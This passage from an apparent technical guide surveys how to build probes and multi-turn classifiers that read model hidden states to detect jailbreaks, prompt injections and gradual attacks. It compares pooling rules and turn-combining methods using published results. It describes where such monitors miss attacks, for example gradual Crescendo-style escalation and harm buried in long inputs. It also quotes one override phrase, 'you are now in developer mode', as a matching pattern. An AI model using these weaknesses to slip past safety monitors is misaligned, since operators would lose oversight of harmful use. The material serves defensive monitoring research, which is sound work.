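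The maximum token score can only rise as tokens are added, so longer texts produce more false alarms. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The probe then flags about 3% of harmless turns of 300 tokens, 21% of harmless dialogues of 2,400 tokens and 63% of harmless texts of 10,000 tokens. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, but a threshold chosen on short prompts can still be far too low for long dialogues.

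Once harm has appeared in a dialogue, every later prefix is also labeled harmful, so a score that never falls suits these labels. With mean pooling, the score of the whole dialogue gradually falls if a user obtains instructions for fraud and then chats about recipes.

The example exaggerates the dilution somewhat. Gemma's attention can carry information about a harmful phrase into later tokens, so more than three tokens may get high scores.

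### Probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) compares several kinds of pooling in probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The error rates below are for Gemini, so they are only a guide to which designs are worth trying on Gemma.

Kramár and colleagues trained almost entirely on short prompts. They list 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, along with short and multi-turn hard negatives that they don't count separately. They left out long inputs because training on them takes far more computing power and infrastructure.

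The test data covered nine distributions. The four harmless ones were ordinary short coding prompts, short hard negatives, multi-turn hard negatives, and ordinary coding requests padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The five attack distributions were short prompts, multi-turn dialogues, long inputs containing a harmful request, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as narratives.

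The multi-turn attacks and hard negatives were both synthetic. The attacks start with harmless or ambiguous cybersecurity questions and become explicitly malicious over several turns. The hard negatives progress in a similar way but never become malicious. The test set has 320 dialogues, and the reported percentages fit a split of 259 attacks and 61 hard negatives.

All the probes read a layer halfway through the model. The two linear probes differ only in how they pool at test time. One takes the mean of the token scores. The other uses the same kind of trained probe but computes an exponential moving average:

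Eⱼ = 0.5zⱼ + 0.5Eⱼ₋₁, with E₀ = 0

Its final score is the highest value that E reaches. The newest token has half the weight in E and the newest three together have 87.5%, so this comes close to taking the maximum over single tokens.

The other probes first pass each hidden state through a small neural network with two layers of width 100, which produces a vector yⱼ. They then use several "heads", each with its own learned vectors, and combine the results:

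- The attention probe computes a weighted average over all tokens for each head and adds up the averages.
- MultiMax takes the highest value of v·yⱼ over all tokens for each head and adds up those values. The heads can pick different tokens.
- The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest window. It has ten heads by default.
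- Two designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs. The final one uses both the highest and the lowest values across the tokens.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The table gives their results for multi-turn dialogues and long inputs. "Maximum at test" means they trained the probe with its own pooling and switched to MultiMax pooling for the test.

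| Classifier | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long ordinary inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 8.20% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear, exponential average | 75.41% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 3.28% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 4.92% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Attention, maximum at test | 70.49% | 2.70% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
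| MultiMax | 3.28% | 30.50% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.84% | 20.85% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 11.48% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | 6.56% | 32.05% | 1.0% | 5.19% |
| Rolling attention, maximum at test | 11.48% | 22.01% | 1.85% | 1.73% |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads, maximum at test | 24.59% | 15.44% | 6.53% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 1.64% | 33.20% | 1.11% | 7.79% |
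| AlphaEvolve, final design | 6.56% | 32.05% | 1.72% | 4.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 19.67% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.11% | 20.85% | 0.2% | 13.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 14.75% | 27.41% | 0.2% | 55.41% |

### What the multi-turn results show about pooling

The mean linear probe missed 63.32% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 8.20% of the hard negatives, which are harmless discussions of cybersecurity. With the exponential average, the probe missed only 5.41% of the attacks but flagged 75.41% of the hard negatives. The selected rolling attention probe had more balanced errors, missing 26.25% of the attacks and flagging 11.48% of the hard negatives.

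Part of this trade-off comes from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues chose on short prompts. When they gave missed attacks less weight in choosing it, the attention probe that takes the maximum at test time flagged 24.59% of the multi-turn hard negatives instead of 70.49%, and missed 16.22% of the attacks instead of 2.70%. The new weighting may also have changed which of the 100 training runs they kept.

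The choice of threshold doesn't fully explain the difference in errors. If a classifier flags dialogues at random, its false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%. They add up to 81% for the exponential average, 72% for the mean and 38% for the selected probe, so the selected probe separates the classes much better at its threshold.

The exponential average probably did badly because the probe was not trained with it. A probe trained on the mean can give some harmless tokens high scores as long as other tokens cancel them out. Taking the highest running average can then produce a high score from those tokens alone, and a long conversation about security has many tokens that could cause this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. When a direction fitted at the last token was used to score every token and the maximum was kept, AUROC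 was lower in all six combinations of concept and model. In the Gemini results, a MultiMax probe trained with its own pooling flagged only 3.28% of the multi-turn hard negatives.

Rolling windows show little sign of beating ordinary attention on multi-turn dialogues. The attention probe's two error rates add up to 39%, nearly the same as for the selected probe. The probes differ much more on long inputs, where the attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks and the rolling probe missed 3.03%. Training the attention probe on long inputs also fixed this, but it raised the training cost 22-fold.

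The linear probes may look worse than they should. They lack the small neural network that the other probes have, so the probes differ in more than how they pool tokens. When reporting a separate experiment on Gemma, Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their training settings suited much larger probes.

Small differences in the multi-turn columns mean little. With 61 hard negatives, a rate of 11.48% is seven dialogues and 8.20% is five. The 95% confidence interval around 11.48% runs from about 6% to 22%. The probes classified finished conversations, so the results don't show how early the probes would have detected an attack.

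### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, using 12 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues that cover subjects such as truthfulness, ethical judgements and news topics. Each example is a single text, and none of the tasks is to detect harmful requests.

Their results table gives median AUROCs of 0.983 for the attention probe, 0.979 for both the rolling attention probe and MultiMax, and 0.951 for the earlier logistic regression. The medians in the accompanying text are slightly lower but also put attention pooling ahead of MultiMax and logistic regression. So when the test data resemble the training data, ordinary attention pooling works at least as well as the designs meant for long inputs.

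Their own linear probe reached only 0.815, far below the logistic regression, and they attribute this to the training settings. Anyone fitting a linear probe on Gemma should therefore tune its settings separately before concluding that a more complex pooling method is better.

### Updating the score as tokens arrive

Attention pooling sounds expensive for a live dialogue, because every new token changes all the weights. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs to store only its current average A and the total weight Z. If a new token has attention score s and value v, the update is:

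Z′ = Z + exp(s)

A′ = A + (exp(s) / Z′) × (v − A)

For example, suppose two tokens with equal weights of 1 have values 1 and 3, so the average A is 2 and the total weight Z is 2. A third token has weight 2 and value 5. Then Z′ = 4 and A′ = 2 + (2/4) × (5 − 2) = 3.5, the same as recomputing (1 + 3 + 2 × 5) / 4 from the start. The code stores the logarithm of Z to avoid very large numbers.

The same update scores every prefix of a stored dialogue in one pass, which suits training on prefix labels. A rolling probe only needs to store the values for the last 10 tokens and the highest window score so far.

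### Last-token and mean pooling on Gemma 3 4B

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compared last-token and mean pooling on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Its detector looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an application's instructions. The detector has no trained weights. At each layer, it finds the stored training examples whose hidden states are most similar to the new input's and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers.

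The inputs were single texts or images, some of the images accompanied by text. Multi-turn inputs remain future work.

| Model and input | Pooling | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, text | Last token | 6.0% | 23.2% | 0.850 |
| Gemma 3 4B, text | Mean | 85.7% | 12.3% | 0.719 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | Last token | 0.0% | 29.3% | 0.829 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | Mean | 1.7% | 24.2% | 0.857 |
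| Phi-3.5, text | Last token | 0.5% | 34.3% | 0.792 |
| Phi-3.5, text | Mean | 83.0% | 13.6% | 0.717 |
| Phi-3.5, images | Last token | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.963 |
| Phi-3.5, images | Mean | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0.875 |

On text, mean pooling made the detector unusable with either model. With Gemma, the detector flagged about 514 of the 600 harmless texts when it used the mean, compared with 36 when it used the last token. The F1 scores understate this difference because F1 does not count harmless texts that are correctly left unflagged. The exception was images on Gemma, where the mean gave a slightly higher F1.

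These figures don't establish that mean-pooled vectors contain less information about harm than last-token vectors. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds to keep false positives at or below 0.1% on validation data, where nearly all the harmless texts were exam questions. The harmless test texts came from reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. A mean over all tokens may reflect the type of text more strongly than the last token does, which would push the scores of these unfamiliar texts past the threshold. An AUROC for each pooling method would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

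*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) does report AUROCs, for a benchmark of texts no longer than 512 tokens. The average AUROC over 20 compliance domains was 0.952 for the last token, 0.932 for the mean over response tokens, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Mean pooling therefore ranked texts less accurately than the last token there too, and averaging over only the response tokens recovered most of the loss.

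### Learned pooling over tokens and layers

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) pools over both tokens and layers. The method first reduces all the token vectors at each layer to one summary vector, then reduces these summaries to a single vector, which a linear classifier scores.

They tried three ways of doing each reduction. Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum in each position of the vectors. The scoring gate learns a weight for each token or layer:

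sᵢ = tanh(w·xᵢ), aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), v = Σ aᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is a token's hidden state in the first step and a layer's summary in the second. The third method, multi-head self-attention, compares every token with every other token before taking the mean or maximum.

| Pooling | Parameters added to Llama | F1 on Llama 3.2 3B | F1 on GPT-OSS-20B | F1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B | F1 on Llama, trained on other data |
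|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.003 million | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 0.10 million | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 72.9 |

All the figures are for single prompts from ToxicChat. In the last column, the training data came from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset of about 89,000 examples. The three methods ranked in the same order on every model, and the gaps were widest on data unlike the training data. Learned pooling therefore seems worthwhile, even with the gate's small number of parameters. None of the models was a Gemma. The methods also change the pooling of tokens and layers together, so the results do not show which change produced the gain.

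The gate cannot give a few harmful tokens much of the total weight in a long input. Its tanh function keeps each score between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In the example with 300 harmless tokens, even a perfect gate would give the three harmful ones only 6.9% of the total weight. The pooled score would rise from −1.92 to −1.45 and stay below the threshold. An attention probe without the tanh does not have this limit.

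On Gemma 3 4B, the gate would need about 92,000 parameters. Self-attention would need about 29 million, assuming the same reduction in vector size that gives 35 million on Llama. Both methods require every token's hidden state at every layer, which takes 4.2 TB for 10,000 eight-turn dialogues. Meyoyan and Del Corro mention that multi-turn conversations could cause memory problems.

Self-attention also slows the model down more than the gate does. Processing a prompt and generating one token took 26.4 milliseconds with Llama alone, 30.9 with the gate and 40.3 with self-attention. For a first multi-turn classifier on Gemma, attention pooling over tokens at one or two well-chosen layers is a more practical way to test whether learned weights help.

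### Which pooling suits which dialogue

For dialogues made up of short turns, the last token of each finished turn is a good starting point. It needs the least storage, and with text inputs to Gemma 3 4B, it gave far fewer false alarms than averaging the tokens. The assistant header is another candidate. Practitioners should check that the final token doesn't reveal the source of the data. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation because all the harmful training prompts ended with a full stop and most harmless ones did not.

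In a gradual attack, several parts of a turn may matter, and attention pooling can learn which ones to weight. The Gemini results favor attention pooling over mean pooling, but they include no last-token probe. It is unknown whether attention pooling beats a last-token probe on multi-turn Gemma data, so a practitioner should train both on the same split. If the probe pools only the current turn's tokens, with the full history in Gemma's context, each turn gets its own score, and a later step can combine the scores.

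For long pasted documents and code, the probe should use a rolling window, because the harmful passage may be a tiny part of the input. The pooling should be the same in training and in operation. The validation data should include long harmless inputs to test for false positives. The 20-head MultiMax probe had the lowest combined error on multi-turn dialogues of all the classifiers in the Gemini table, but it flagged 82.14% of long ordinary inputs.

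Mean pooling makes more sense when the harm is spread through a reply than when it is confined to one phrase. An assistant that encourages a lonely user to depend on it may do so in mild wording throughout a message, with no token that stands out. The mean should cover only the assistant's tokens in that turn, since including the user's messages and earlier replies would dilute the signal. This reasoning follows from how averaging works, and none of these studies tested it on such conversations.

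A probe's score on the last token alone is a poor basis for stopping a reply while Gemma is still writing it. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked harmfulness probes through the written reasoning of models including R1-Llama-8B and several Qwen3 models. The maximum and average scores stayed stable as the text grew, but the last-token score did not. A rolling window or a running attention average suits this case better, and both need only a small, fixed amount of memory per dialogue.

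## Combining turns into a judgement on the dialogue

A probe that runs at the end of every turn produces a list of scores, but the operator has to make one decision about the dialogue. When Gemma processes the full history, the newest hidden state can reflect earlier turns, so the latest score may be enough unless evidence of harm fades as the conversation moves on to harmless subjects. The operator can instead apply a fixed rule to all the scores so far, measure how the hidden states change between turns, or train a second model on the sequence of turn vectors.

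### Fixed rules for turn scores

Suppose a probe scores two five-turn dialogues and the operator's threshold is 0.5. The exponential average below is the one used earlier for tokens, and again starts from zero.

| | Dialogue A | Dialogue B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn scores | 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Exponential average after each turn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.05, 0.38, 0.24, 0.17, 0.13 |

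The maximum flags both dialogues, the mean flags neither, and the exponential average flags only A. The mean misses A, a gradual attack, because the harmless early turns lower the average. The exponential average avoids a false alarm on B if the second turn came from a novelist asking how con artists win a victim's trust, but it misses a harmful request if the user asked for a working scam.

Because the average starts from zero, it is only half the first score after the first turn, so an openly harmful opening message that scores 0.99 reaches 0.495 and is not flagged. An operator who smooths scores, as *AERIC* also does, can avoid this by starting from the first score or choosing a separate threshold for the smoothed score.

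Averages also cannot build up suspicion. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that if every turn scores 0.4, any weighted average of the scores is 0.4, whether the dialogue has three turns or thirty. Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds a bonus for persistence:

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of suspicious turns + other bonuses

The other bonuses are for several kinds of suspicious phrase, rising scores and repeated rewordings of one request. A dialogue of four turns that each score 0.5 gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which is above Corll's threshold of 0.7.

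On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless dialogues, this rule caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.20% of the harmless dialogues. The turn scores came from matching phrases such as "you are now in developer mode", not from hidden states, and nearly all the attacks were synthetic dialogues built from sentences in the categories the detector matches. On two other datasets, whose attacks lack such phrases, the rule caught nothing. The result also depended on a numerical coincidence. When Corll raised the persistence weight from 0.375 to 0.400, the share of attacks caught rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because attacks that scored 0.3 on every turn now reached exactly 0.7. Using the rule with a Gemma probe would require retuning it and defining a suspicious turn, since a sigmoid score is never exactly zero.

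A cumulative sum (CUSUM) handles weak but persistent evidence more directly. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply one to risk scores computed from the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + logit(sₜ) − κ), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) and G₀ = 0

The constant κ is the average logit in harmless dialogues. If κ is −1.39, the logit of 0.20, the sum after each turn is 0, 0, 0.54, 1.72, 4.50 for dialogue A and 0, 2.23, 1.42, 0.61, 0 for dialogue B. An alarm threshold of 3 flags only A. A dialogue that scores 0.35 on every turn never crosses 0.5 under the other three rules, but its sum grows by 0.77 per turn and crosses 3 on the fourth turn.

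If κ is set to the harmless average, the CUSUM sum does not tend to fall during an ordinary dialogue, so random variation will push it over any fixed threshold if the dialogue is long enough. Setting κ slightly higher corrects this. CUSUM's optimality proof assumes independent observations, but Gemma's hidden states are computed from the full history and can reflect the same suspicious sentence turn after turn, so the sum can count the same evidence many times.

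### False positives over a whole dialogue

The maximum rule is attractive because one harmful turn is enough to make a dialogue harmful. Its cost, as with tokens, is that false alarms accumulate with length. If a probe flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

so the operator flags about 18% of harmless 20-turn dialogues. To keep the rate for such dialogues at 1%, the probe would have to flag only about 0.05% of turns.

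Turns in a real dialogue are not independent. A novelist who discusses a poisoning plot will probably stay on it for many turns, and a probe that wrongly flags one of those turns is likely to flag the next. With full-history input, the sentence that caused the first false alarm also stays in Gemma's context. If the probe flagged either every turn of a harmless dialogue or none, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would also be a 1% rate per dialogue. If false alarms cluster only partly, the rate per dialogue is between 1% and 18%.

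The rate per turn therefore doesn't determine the rate per dialogue, which the operator has to measure directly. To do this, the operator computes the highest score in each harmless validation dialogue and chooses the threshold from those values. The validation dialogues should be as long as those in real use. Skipping this step can lead to many false positives, as the 51% rate that Qiu and Li measured on single turns shows.

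### Activation velocity

All of these rules reduce each turn to one number before combining turns. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, combine the vectors instead. They define activation velocity as the difference between the hidden states at successive user messages:

vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is the hidden state at one layer after the model has read the dialogue up to and including the user's t-th message. Their method, NeuroFilter, trains a linear probe on these differences. It then adds up the probe's outputs (without the constant) to get the cumulative drift:

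Cₜ = w·v₁ + w·v₂ + … + w·vₜ

The middle terms cancel, leaving Cₜ = w·(aₜ − a₀). Suppose the hidden state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then (2, 1), then (2, 3), and w = (0.5, 1). The three steps contribute 0.5, 1.5 and 2, for a total of 4. A dialogue that jumped straight to (2, 3) would also score 4, so the score does not distinguish a gradual approach from a sudden one. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that it measures total displacement and does not retain the path.

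Velocity does affect training, because the probe learns which steps, rather than which positions, are typical of attacks. Subtracting the first vector also removes the system prompt's initial contribution to the score. At run time the operator needs only the first and current vectors, so the extra computation and storage are negligible.

In the main experiment, which concerns privacy, an AI agent holds a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent who is entitled to only some of the information. There were 80 dialogues of 20 exchanges each (an exchange is a user message and the reply), half for training and half for testing. With GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the probe detected every test attack within three exchanges and rarely flagged harmless dialogues. It detected all the attacks from other attack programs within seven exchanges. With the threshold set to zero instead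 of the value chosen by cross-validation, it detected them within five, but one harmless dialogue then stayed flagged for longer on GPT-OSS.

A second experiment is closer to general harm. It used 450 attacks that each split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, and 450 harmless dialogues. The six models included Gemma 4 26B, so this is one of the few multi-turn results on a current Gemma model. Accuracy exceeded 80% after three exchanges and peaked above 90% on all six models. Das and Fioretto give each model's values only in charts, and accuracy alone does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

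The evidence that velocity itself helped is weak. In one comparison on Qwen2.5 32B, a probe trained on the total displacement since the start did about as well. The velocity probe gave one false alarm on the insurance dialogues and caught every Crescendo attack, while the displacement probe made no errors on those dialogues but missed two attacks. Das and Fioretto call these findings preliminary. They do not compare velocity with an ordinary probe on the current full-history hidden state, which is the alternative that needs the least compute and the one a Gemma user will already have.

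The privacy results may not carry over to harm in general either. On single prompts with GPT-OSS, a probe trained on ordinary jailbreaks never exceeded 65% accuracy at detecting privacy violations in the insurance scenario. Ordinary conversation also moves the hidden states, as Sun and colleagues found with agents that had completed harmless tasks. A velocity probe therefore needs training data with harmless dialogues as long as the attacks, or it may learn to measure dialogue length instead of harm.

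### The shape of a dialogue's path

Cumulative drift discards the path a dialogue takes, but a richer description would keep it. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) turns every message into a vector and treats the dialogue as a path through those points. It measures the path's length, the distance between its ends, its directness and when unusual jumps occur. For example, a path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has length 7, but its ends are 5 apart, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71.

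Their vectors are word-frequency vectors or text embeddings of separate messages, not hidden states. Their classifiers also have the unusual task of predicting whether an attack succeeds, since all 7,525 dialogues are Crescendo attacks. The attacks target four language models, none of them Gemma.

Dialogue length inflated Ozmen and Majumdar's first AUROC of 0.991. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight exchanges, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. Removing the number of exchanges from the features changed nothing, because the path's length encodes the same information. When they cut every dialogue to its first six exchanges and dropped shorter dialogues, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. At the classifiers' thresholds, about seven in ten predictions of success were wrong.

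Cutting the dialogues removed the length cue, but it also excluded most of the successful attacks. Only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successes lasted six exchanges, so the modest figure describes the slowest 12%. AUROC was still 0.61 with only the first two exchanges, so they contain some information about the outcome.

These results don't show that path shape separates attacks from harmless dialogues, because the data contain no harmless dialogues. A practitioner could derive the same features from Gemma's turn vectors with almost no extra computation, but this evidence suggests they would add little to a probe. The features should also come from dialogues of equal length, because path length grows with every message.

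### Recurrent networks over turns

Instead of choosing a rule or a list of features, a developer can train a model to combine the turns. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it after each turn. In a common type called a GRU, the update is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × cₜ

Here hₜ is the state after turn t, cₜ is a proposed new state, and zₜ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old state to replace. The network computes both cₜ and zₜ from the new turn's vector and the old state. The exponential average is the special case where zₜ is always 0.5 and cₜ is the turn score. A GRU can learn to ignore small talk and keep a suspicious detail for twenty turns.

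This flexibility requires data. A one-layer GRU with a state of 128 numbers needs about a million weights to process vectors from Gemma 3 4B, compared with 2,560 for a linear probe. With only a few thousand dialogues, it makes more sense to feed the network the probe's turn scores or a few principal components of each vector.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) trains a GRU on eight hand-designed features of each exchange, including how far the topic has drifted from the opening, how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. The paper's benchmark has 1,200 synthetic dialogues of eight user turns each, and pairs each type of attack with harmless dialogues on similar topics. The table gives results on 240 test dialogues, at thresholds meant to catch 90% of attacks.

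| Detector | AUROC | Harmless dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest topic drift in any exchange | 0.553 | 66.7% |
| Highest fixed-weight sum of three signals | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| Small network on the highest value of each feature | 0.787 | 60.8% |
| GRU | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| GRU trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the transcript | 1.000 | 0.0% |

The third and fourth rows suggest that order matters, because taking the highest value of each feature discards it. But these dialogues were generated from templates, so their order may be more regular than in real attacks, and GPT-4o-mini's perfect score suggests that the text contains obvious clues to the label. A sequence model can also learn little beyond the turn-by-turn patterns of the attacks in its training set. When Mishra and colleagues left one of five attack types out of training, the version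 of the GRU designed to cope with new types averaged an AUROC of only 0.647 on the missing type.

### The hierarchical detector built on E5

A transformer can also combine turns, letting each turn's vector draw directly on any other, whereas a GRU compresses the past into one state. Hu and colleagues built the largest test of this approach, using embeddings from the text-embedding model multilingual E5-base instead of a chat model's hidden states.

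Their detector has two levels. E5 first encodes each turn separately, up to 256 tokens, into a summary vector of 768 numbers and a vector for every token. A four-layer transformer then takes up to 24 turn summaries, along with each turn's position and speaker. In each layer, self-attention compares the turns with one another, and cross-attention uses the token vectors to pick out telling words or phrases. A linear classifier produces the final score. The developers trained the upper level alone for two passes through 98,626 dialogues, then trained both levels together for four more.

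The test set has 8,182 safe dialogues and 5,856 jailbreaks, with a median of eight turns. The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe dialogues. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the prompted models in the comparison, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. The detector had the advantage of training on examples labelled under the same convention as the test set, which counts failed attacks as safe.

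Removing parts of the upper level shows what each contributes:

| Upper level | AUROC | Jailbreaks caught | Safe dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention and cross-attention | 0.987 | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention only | 0.980 | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 0.967 | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Mean of the turn vectors | 0.960 | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing turns accounts for most of the additional jailbreaks detected, and access to individual tokens nearly halves the false alarms. The model in the last row, the learned equivalent of the mean rule, misses about a quarter of the jailbreaks, three times as many as the full model. Its AUROC is still high at 0.960, so much of the information is in the individual turns. The ablations do not include a maximum over turns, which would be a harder rule to beat.

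The number of transformer layers mattered less. One layer detected 90.3% of the jailbreaks, three detected 89.8%, and four detected 92.1%. Detection did not improve steadily with more layers, so differences of a point or two may come from chance in training.

Hu and colleagues also examined how the model's self-attention is spread across turns. In safe dialogues, about 40% of it goes to the first three turns, while in jailbreaks relatively more goes to later turns. They interpret this as the model learning to detect escalation. Dialogue length could produce some of the same pattern, because the sample included any dialogue with at least four turns, and only long dialogues have a fourteenth turn to attend to.

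### Replacing E5 with Gemma's hidden states

A developer could keep the upper level and give it Gemma's turn vectors. E5 differs mainly in that it reads each turn alone, so only the upper level can connect turns. With Gemma's full-history states, the upper level might add less than it does with E5, or it might recover details from earlier turns that are weak or missing in the latest vector.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned E5 and report that this worked better than leaving its weights frozen. The new detector would lose that benefit because Gemma stays frozen, but it could reuse vectors that an assistant has already computed. E5, by contrast, is a separate model of 278 million parameters that has to process every turn.

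Gemma's vectors are also wider, and a layer that shrinks them from 2,560 numbers to 768 needs about two million weights. Cross-attention requires a vector for every token. At the test set's average of 1,962 tokens per dialogue, storing these vectors for one layer of Gemma 3 4B takes about 10 MB per dialogue, or about 1 TB for a training set as large as theirs. Self-attention alone needs only one vector per turn, so it is the natural version to try first.

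Whether the swap would improve detection needs testing. A test could compare three detectors on the same Gemma vectors and the same split: a probe on the latest turn, the maximum of the turn scores, and a small transformer over the turns. If the transformer does no better than the latest-turn probe, Gemma's attention has probably already combined the turns. It would also help to repeat the comparison with each turn's vector extracted without its history, since that setting is closer to E5's.

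### Measuring how early a detector fires

An operator who wants to prevent harm rather than review it afterwards needs the detector to fire before the assistant complies. Hu and colleagues define the detection turn as the first turn at which the score for the dialogue so far reaches the threshold, or infinity if it never does. In the banking dialogue, the user asks for the fraudulent script in turn 3, so a detector that first fires at turn 5 is two turns late, after the assistant has already written the script.

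Yan and colleagues measure detection lead, which is the number of the exchange in which the assistant first complies minus the number of the exchange in which the detector first fires. A reply counts as compliance if at least two of three automated judges label it harmful. The detector runs before the assistant replies, so even a lead of zero is early enough to block the harmful reply.

SafeDream extracts features from the hidden state at layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B and passes them to a small transformer that predicts how they will change. When the cumulative sum is high but below the alarm threshold, the transformer simulates the next three exchanges, eight times with messages from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. A large gap between the two sets of simulations triggers an early alarm. Yan and colleagues credit the simulations with most of the early warning and the cumulative sum with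 keeping false alarms down. The gap shows that an attacker could succeed from this point, not that the user is an attacker.

On three multi-turn datasets, SafeDream had an average lead of 1.06 to 1.20 exchanges, an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 and a false positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five guard models that judged each turn separately had negative average leads. The strongest competitor, which alters the language model's weights, had shorter leads of 0.31 to 0.55 exchanges but a lower false positive rate of 4.2% to 5.9%. Some of SafeDream's longer lead may therefore come from a lower threshold for raising an alarm.

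Time to detection is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate per dialogue at the same threshold, because a detector can always flag attacks earlier by firing more often. The GRU from Mishra and colleagues flagged attacks with an average of 1.83 exchanges left in the dialogue, and it flagged 0.8% of harmless dialogues. The version trained to ignore attack type flagged attacks with an average of 3.65 exchanges left, but it also flagged 29.2% of harmless dialogues.

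Average lead times can also leave out missed attacks. If a detector flags six attacks one turn early and misses four others, its average lead among detected attacks is one turn. Reporting the share of attacks caught by each turn avoids this problem, because this detector's share would never rise above 60%. Papers also count turns differently and measure from different points (the start of harm, the first compliant reply or the end of the dialogue), so their detection times are rarely comparable.

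### Training on prefixes

A live detector receives only the turns so far, so a sequence model should be trained on dialogue prefixes. A model trained only on finished dialogues learns what an attack looks like after it has ended, and at turn 2 its input is unlike anything in its training data. The detector from Hu and colleagues also lets each turn attend to later ones, which is reasonable for finished transcripts, but in a live dialogue those turns do not exist yet.

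Prefix training adds little computation with a GRU or a causal transformer, because both use only the current and earlier turns. One pass over the turn vectors gives a score after every turn, and the training loss compares each score with that prefix's label. A model that attends in both directions needs a separate pass for each prefix, so the developer can save time by using only prefixes that end at a few random turns in each dialogue.

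Mishra and colleagues trained their GRU at every exchange, using the whole dialogue's label each time. Because that label can be wrong for early exchanges, they weighted exchange t of n by t/n, so the first exchange of an eight-exchange dialogue counts one-eighth as much as the last. Their dialogues record where each attack begins, so they could have labelled each prefix correctly instead.

Short prefixes are mostly labelled harmless and long ones are more often labelled harmful, so a sequence model can lower its loss by predicting harm from the number of turns. The developer can remove this cue by sampling training prefixes so that the share labelled harmful is the same at every turn number. The developer should also give each dialogue the same total weight, or a 40-turn dialogue will influence the model as much as ten four-turn dialogues.

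## Fitting the classifier, setting its threshold and comparing it with guard models

Once the practitioner has a vector or a list of scores for each dialogue, they fit a classifier and choose the score above which it flags a dialogue. Choosing the threshold needs at least as much care as fitting the classifier. Harmful dialogues are rare in ordinary traffic, so even if a classifier separates the classes well, most of the dialogues it flags can still be harmless.

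### A default recipe

Regularised logistic regression is a good first classifier because it has only one important setting, C. Fitting it means minimising

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C × (loss₁ + … + lossₙ)

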